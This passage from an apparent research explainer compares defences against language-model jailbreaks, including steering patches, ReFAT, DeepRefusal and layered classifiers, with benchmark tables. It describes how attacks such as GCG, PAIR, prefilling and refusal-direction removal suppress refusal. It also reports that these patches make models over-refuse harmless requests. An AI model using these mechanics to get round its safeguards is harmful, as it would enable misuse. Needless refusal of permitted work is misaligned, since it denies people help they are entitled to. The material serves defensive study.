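| Patch | Qwen 2.5 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% / 1.4% | 32.2% / 0.8% | 31.2% / 2.9% | 18.2% / 1.2% | 18.0% / 1.4% |
| AlphaSteer | 92.5% / 5.8% | 73.2% / 4.2% | 87.7% / 26.2% | 65.8% / 5.2% | 79.7% / 25.2% |
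| AdaSteer | 87.9% / 15.6% | 77.2% / 4.0% | 88.5% / 34.7% | 87.6% / 13.3% | 73.6% / 15.8% |
| AST | 95.6% / 33.2% | 89.9% / 36.8% | 88.4% / 52.2% | 87.1% / 71.6% | 62.5% / 5.5% |
| CAST | 82.5% / 17.6% | 67.5% / 8.6% | 81.5% / 29.2% | 58.5% / 23.2% | 44.6% / 5.4% |

A patch that fixed only the original prompt would raise the first figure by five points, because the original is one of 20. The figure rose by 27 to 69 points, so every patch fixed much more than the original wording.

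The AlphaSteer patch came close to following the meaning of prompts on Qwen, where it more than doubled refusals of harmful prompts and raised the refusal rate for harmless ones by only about four points. On Gemma, AST raised both rates by about 70 points, so it hardly distinguished between harmful and harmless prompts. On Llama 3.1, every patch made the model refuse more than a quarter of the harmless prompts.

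The type of error also varied. With AlphaSteer, Llama 3.1 answered most harmless prompts that contained the harmful words but often refused those with the same structure as the harmful prompts, so the patch was evidently responding in part to the form of the requests. With CAST, Gemma made more errors on harmless prompts that contained the harmful words.

These results don't show what happens when someone repairs a single failure, because Canesse and colleagues fitted each patch to a pool of prompts. CAST learned its test from about 1,500 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts per model. AlphaSteer and AdaSteer learned partly from reworded failures like those in the evaluation, though not the same ones. AST found its direction using only harmless prompts with refusing and complying endings attached. It protects against rewordings because it pushes every prompt towards refusal.

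The averages can also hide gaps. A patch that never worked on translations could still score 90%, since only two of the 20 harmful prompts are translations. When GPT-4o wrote the similar prompts instead, some scores changed by about ten points, but the average ranking of the four patches stayed the same.

General ability scores don't reliably show whether a repair has made a model refuse more harmless prompts. CAST lowered Llama 3.1's score on the MMLU exam by less than 0.1 points while refusals of harmless prompts rose tenfold. With AlphaSteer, by contrast, Mistral refused only 4.2% of harmless prompts, but its MMLU score fell from 62.0% to 51.7%. The PatchBench score would not reflect this drop, because any response to a harmless prompt other than a refusal counts as a success, however bad the response is.

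### Training a model without its refusal signal

In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) tried a more ambitious repair that would protect a model against jailbreaks in general without training it on any.

The researchers first checked whether different jailbreaks have similar effects inside a model. They ran GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a set of hand-written templates against three models, and kept the prompts that worked. For each attack, they averaged the shifts it caused in the models' activations on harmful requests. All four attacks moved the activations against the refusal direction, much more consistently than chance would explain.

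This could have been a by-product of the jailbreaks' success rather than its cause, so they also left each jailbreak in place and reset the activation's position along the refusal direction to the average for plain harmful requests. In the earlier two-number example, this moves the request with a suffix from (2, −1) to (6, 2). Its projection rises from 1 to 6, and the component at right angles to the refusal direction stays the same. After this change, success rates fell sharply for every attack.

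This test, which the experiment on the single Qwen suffix lacked, strengthens the case that losing this signal matters. It is still not conclusive, because a change can restore refusal without undoing what the jailbreak did.

If jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal, a trainer can imitate them by removing it directly. Refusal-feature adversarial training (ReFAT) does this in a loop:

1. Estimate the refusal direction at each layer from a small sample of harmful and harmless requests.
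2. Give the model a harmful request and, some of the time, remove that direction from its activations.
3. Train the model to refuse anyway.
4. Estimate the direction again every few steps, because training changes it.

For a harmful request $x$ and a refusal $y$, the loss is

$$-p\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log f_\theta(y\mid x,\mathbf{H}-\mathbf{R})\big]-(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log f_\theta(y\mid x,\mathbf{H})\big]$$

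where $f_\theta$ is the probability the model gives the refusal, $\mathbf{H}$ stands for its activations, $\mathbf{R}$ for the refusal directions, and $p$ is how often the trainer removes them. The model also trains on helpful answers to harmless requests, with nothing removed. Once training ends, it runs normally.

The idea is that a model without its usual signal that a request is harmful has to rely on other evidence. The method also takes relatively little computation. R2D2, which searches for GCG suffixes during training, needs about 1,700 times as much.

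Yu and colleagues compared ReFAT with training on the same examples without removing anything. The last column shows refusals of questions from a test called XSTest that look harmful but are harmless.

| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Hand-written | Direction removed | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 27.1% | 29.9% | 2.1% | 7.1% | 53.3% | 2.8% |
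| Llama 3 8B, same examples | 28.3% | 29.1% | 1.5% | 7.2% | 50.8% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% | 10.4% | 2.4% |
| Mistral 7B, original | 63.5% | 69.7% | 77.4% | 72.9% | 85.6% | 7.6% |
| Mistral 7B, same examples | 57.5% | 43.4% | 50.1% | 15.3% | 70.0% | 11.6% |
| Mistral 7B, ReFAT | 16.6% | 21.8% | 28.5% | 6.5% | 21.1% | 11.6% |
| Gemma 7B, original | 61.4% | 38.4% | 13.0% | 26.2% | 92.8% | 10.8% |
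| Gemma 7B, same examples | 54.7% | 29.5% | 11.8% | 9.9% | 44.2% | 11.6% |
| Gemma 7B, ReFAT | 11.6% | 8.8% | 6.5% | 9.9% | 18.8% | 11.3% |

The training did not include the first four attacks. On Gemma, training on the examples alone reduced GCG's success rate by about seven points, while ReFAT reduced it by 50. Refusals of harmless requests were about equally common with both methods, so ReFAT's advantage doesn't come from refusing more of everything. Against hand-written jailbreaks on Gemma, training on the examples alone worked as well as ReFAT.

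The results for refusals of harmless questions are probably better than they would be on questions from another source, because the training data included 150 XSTest questions and the test used another 100 from the same set.

Some of the jailbreaks that still worked on the trained Llama model had made it switch to another language, such as Italian, or to very colloquial English. Yu and colleagues suggest that the requests they used to estimate the refusal direction were too uniform. The repair also protected the model against attacks not used in training, but it worked less well for kinds of language missing from those requests.

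They also argue that removing the refusal direction is close to the worst thing an attacker could do to the activations, because directions from the last few layers did more damage than nearly all of 99 random ones. But an activation has thousands of dimensions, so 99 random directions are unlikely to include anything close to the most damaging one.

### Did the improvement hold up?

Coalson and Hong (2026) left ReFAT out of their comparison in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* because ReFAT had no official code and they couldn't reliably reproduce its results.

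Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, retrained ReFAT on eight models. It scored worse than no defence on five of them, on a combined measure of harmful responses, response quality, wrong refusals and exam results. On Qwen 2.5 7B, ReFAT lowered the average harm score from 0.80 to 0.73 when the weights were edited to remove the refusal direction, but raised it from 0.10 to 0.53 under prefilling. Wrong refusals fell from 5.1% to 3.9% with ReFAT, so they don't explain the poor result.

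Neither of those attacks is a prompt, so the results don't contradict the figures for GCG or PAIR. Brugere and colleagues are also proposing a rival defence. Still, ReFAT trains models to withstand removal of the refusal direction, and it barely helped against that attack.

The refusal direction may move too much during training. *Beyond Surface Alignment* describes DeepRefusal, which is similar to ReFAT but finds the direction once and keeps it fixed. Its training removes the direction at random layers and tokens, and adds examples of recovering from a harmful opening. After this training, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 0.2% of requests when the researchers removed the direction. The figure was 75.8% when they re-estimated the direction during training, as ReFAT does.

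They also varied how often training removed the direction. CodeAttack, in the third column, rewrites a request as a programming task.

| Chance of removal | GCG success | CodeAttack success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 46.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 34.0% | 14.0% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 22.0% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 0.0% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 2.0% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 49.5% |

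This table suggests that a general increase in refusals explains only a small part of the drop in GCG's success between 0 and 0.5. Refusals of harmless prompts rose by 8.5 points over that range. If the model had become equally more reluctant to answer everything, GCG's success would have fallen from 50% to about 45%, but it fell to 2%. Above 0.5, the model mainly just refused more. Refusals of harmless prompts rose by another 21 points, and there was almost no attack success left to remove.

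DeepRefusal's training included no attacks like CodeAttack, and how well it protected against CodeAttack depended on the model. It nearly eliminated the attack's success on both Llama models and on Gemma, but the attack still succeeded 73.5% of the time on Mistral.

### Building several refusal signals

Coalson and Hong think these methods keep strengthening one signal when they should build several. Their method finds a refusal direction, removes it, and trains the model to refuse without it. It repeats this for up to ten rounds, each time looking for a new direction and removing it along with the earlier ones.

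One version of the experiment removed only the latest direction each time. The Llama 3 8B model trained this way also learned ten directions, but when all ten were removed at once, it answered 97% of harmful requests. The model trained with the full method answered 1%, because it had learned ways to refuse that didn't depend on any of the ten.

They tested this and four other kinds of training on five models with six attacks, running new GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR searches against each trained model. CAT trains a model to withstand harmful changes to its embeddings, and LAT trains it to withstand harmful changes to its internal activations. The table shows the published results averaged over the five models.

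| Training | Attack success | Harmless look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 28.4% | 7.6% |
| Recovery examples | 11.1% | 41.2% |
| CAT | 4.5% | 53.6% |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 40.4% |
| LAT | 2.1% | 38.8% |
| Several refusal signals | 1.6% | 20.4% |

Every method made the models much safer under attack but much worse at telling harmful questions from harmless ones that resemble them. Coalson and Hong report that their models complied with 88.5% of harmless prompts, but half of that average comes from ordinary instructions that hardly any model refuses. On the harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, refusals rose from 7.6% to 20.4%. The rise was largest on Llama 2, from 28% to 54%, while refusals fell slightly on Qwen 2.5 14B. There were only 50 of these questions, so a single answer changes a model's refusal rate by two percentage points.

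FlipAttack, which reverses the order of the words, was well above the 1.6% average on Gemma 2 9B, where it still succeeded on 21.5% of requests. Three of the other methods had reduced its success rate on that model to 6% or less.

Training a model against attacks on its activations can concentrate refusal in fewer directions. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) reports that after this training, two directions captured most of the difference that refusal makes to the activations. A single vector taken from the trained model then defeated its refusal more easily, although vectors taken from other models worked less well. So a repaired model can resist known attacks better but be easier to break with a new attack built from its own activations.

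### Frontier models

Frontier models are harder to judge because their developers add other defences. OpenAI relies on the model's own refusals, classifiers that monitor for harmful use, and later detection of abusive accounts. A user who fails to get a harmful answer may not know which defence was responsible.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports how often the models themselves refused requests on the company's set of jailbreak tests for cyberattacks. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5%, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had thus released a model that did not refuse about two in five of these requests, and was relying on other safeguards to catch many of them.

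We can see how the layers hide each other with a simple calculation. If a model refuses a share $r$ of jailbreaks and a classifier independently blocks a share $c$ of the rest, the share that gets through is

$$(1-r)(1-c)$$

Astra refuses 91.5% of the jailbreaks, so with a hypothetical classifier that catches 90% of the rest, 0.85% would get through. A model that refuses only 59% would do about as well with a classifier that catches 97.9%. The two products would look the same from outside, but if the classifier failed, Astra would let through 8.5% of the jailbreaks and the other model 41%.

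OpenAI retests each model on jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that it still blocks them. In PatchBench's terms, this tests the original failures but not their neighbours. OpenAI also runs new automated searches for jailbreaks, which better test whether a repair also protects against similar prompts. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, such searches found universal jailbreaks, so at least some failures in recent frontier models are general weaknesses. OpenAI says it responded by improving the defences around the model.

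OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra handles unsafe requests better than its predecessor and refuses fewer harmless ones, but it gives no rates. But for accounts that seem risky, OpenAI makes the same model refuse a wider range of requests, and it expects the checks around the model to interrupt some legitimate work, including defensive security work.

Sending the same jailbreaks to a Claude Fable model and its Mythos counterpart would separate the layers more cleanly. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and so are their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* explains that the difference is that Fable has classifiers on top. The comparison would therefore show how many jailbreaks the model refuses by itself and how many the classifiers catch.

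Anthropic concluded from its tests of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that breaking its cybersecurity safeguards was extremely difficult but possible. It found no jailbreak of critical severity for Fable 5.1. Classifiers are a major part of the safeguards in both cases, so we can't infer from these results how robust the model's refusal is.

The classifiers also block some harmless requests. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1's classifiers a wide safety margin, but they block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi complains that a very broad range of biology questions led the system to switch from Fable 5 to an older model. A model can therefore have a low rate of wrong refusals while the product built on it turns away many harmless questions.

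The results for models' own refusals are mixed. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 responded safely to most harmful requests made in a single message and had one of the lowest rates of wrong refusals among recent models. These results are encouraging, but they mostly concern plain requests. Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in a coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic found that it also refused legitimate requests more often and was slightly more vulnerable to prefilling.
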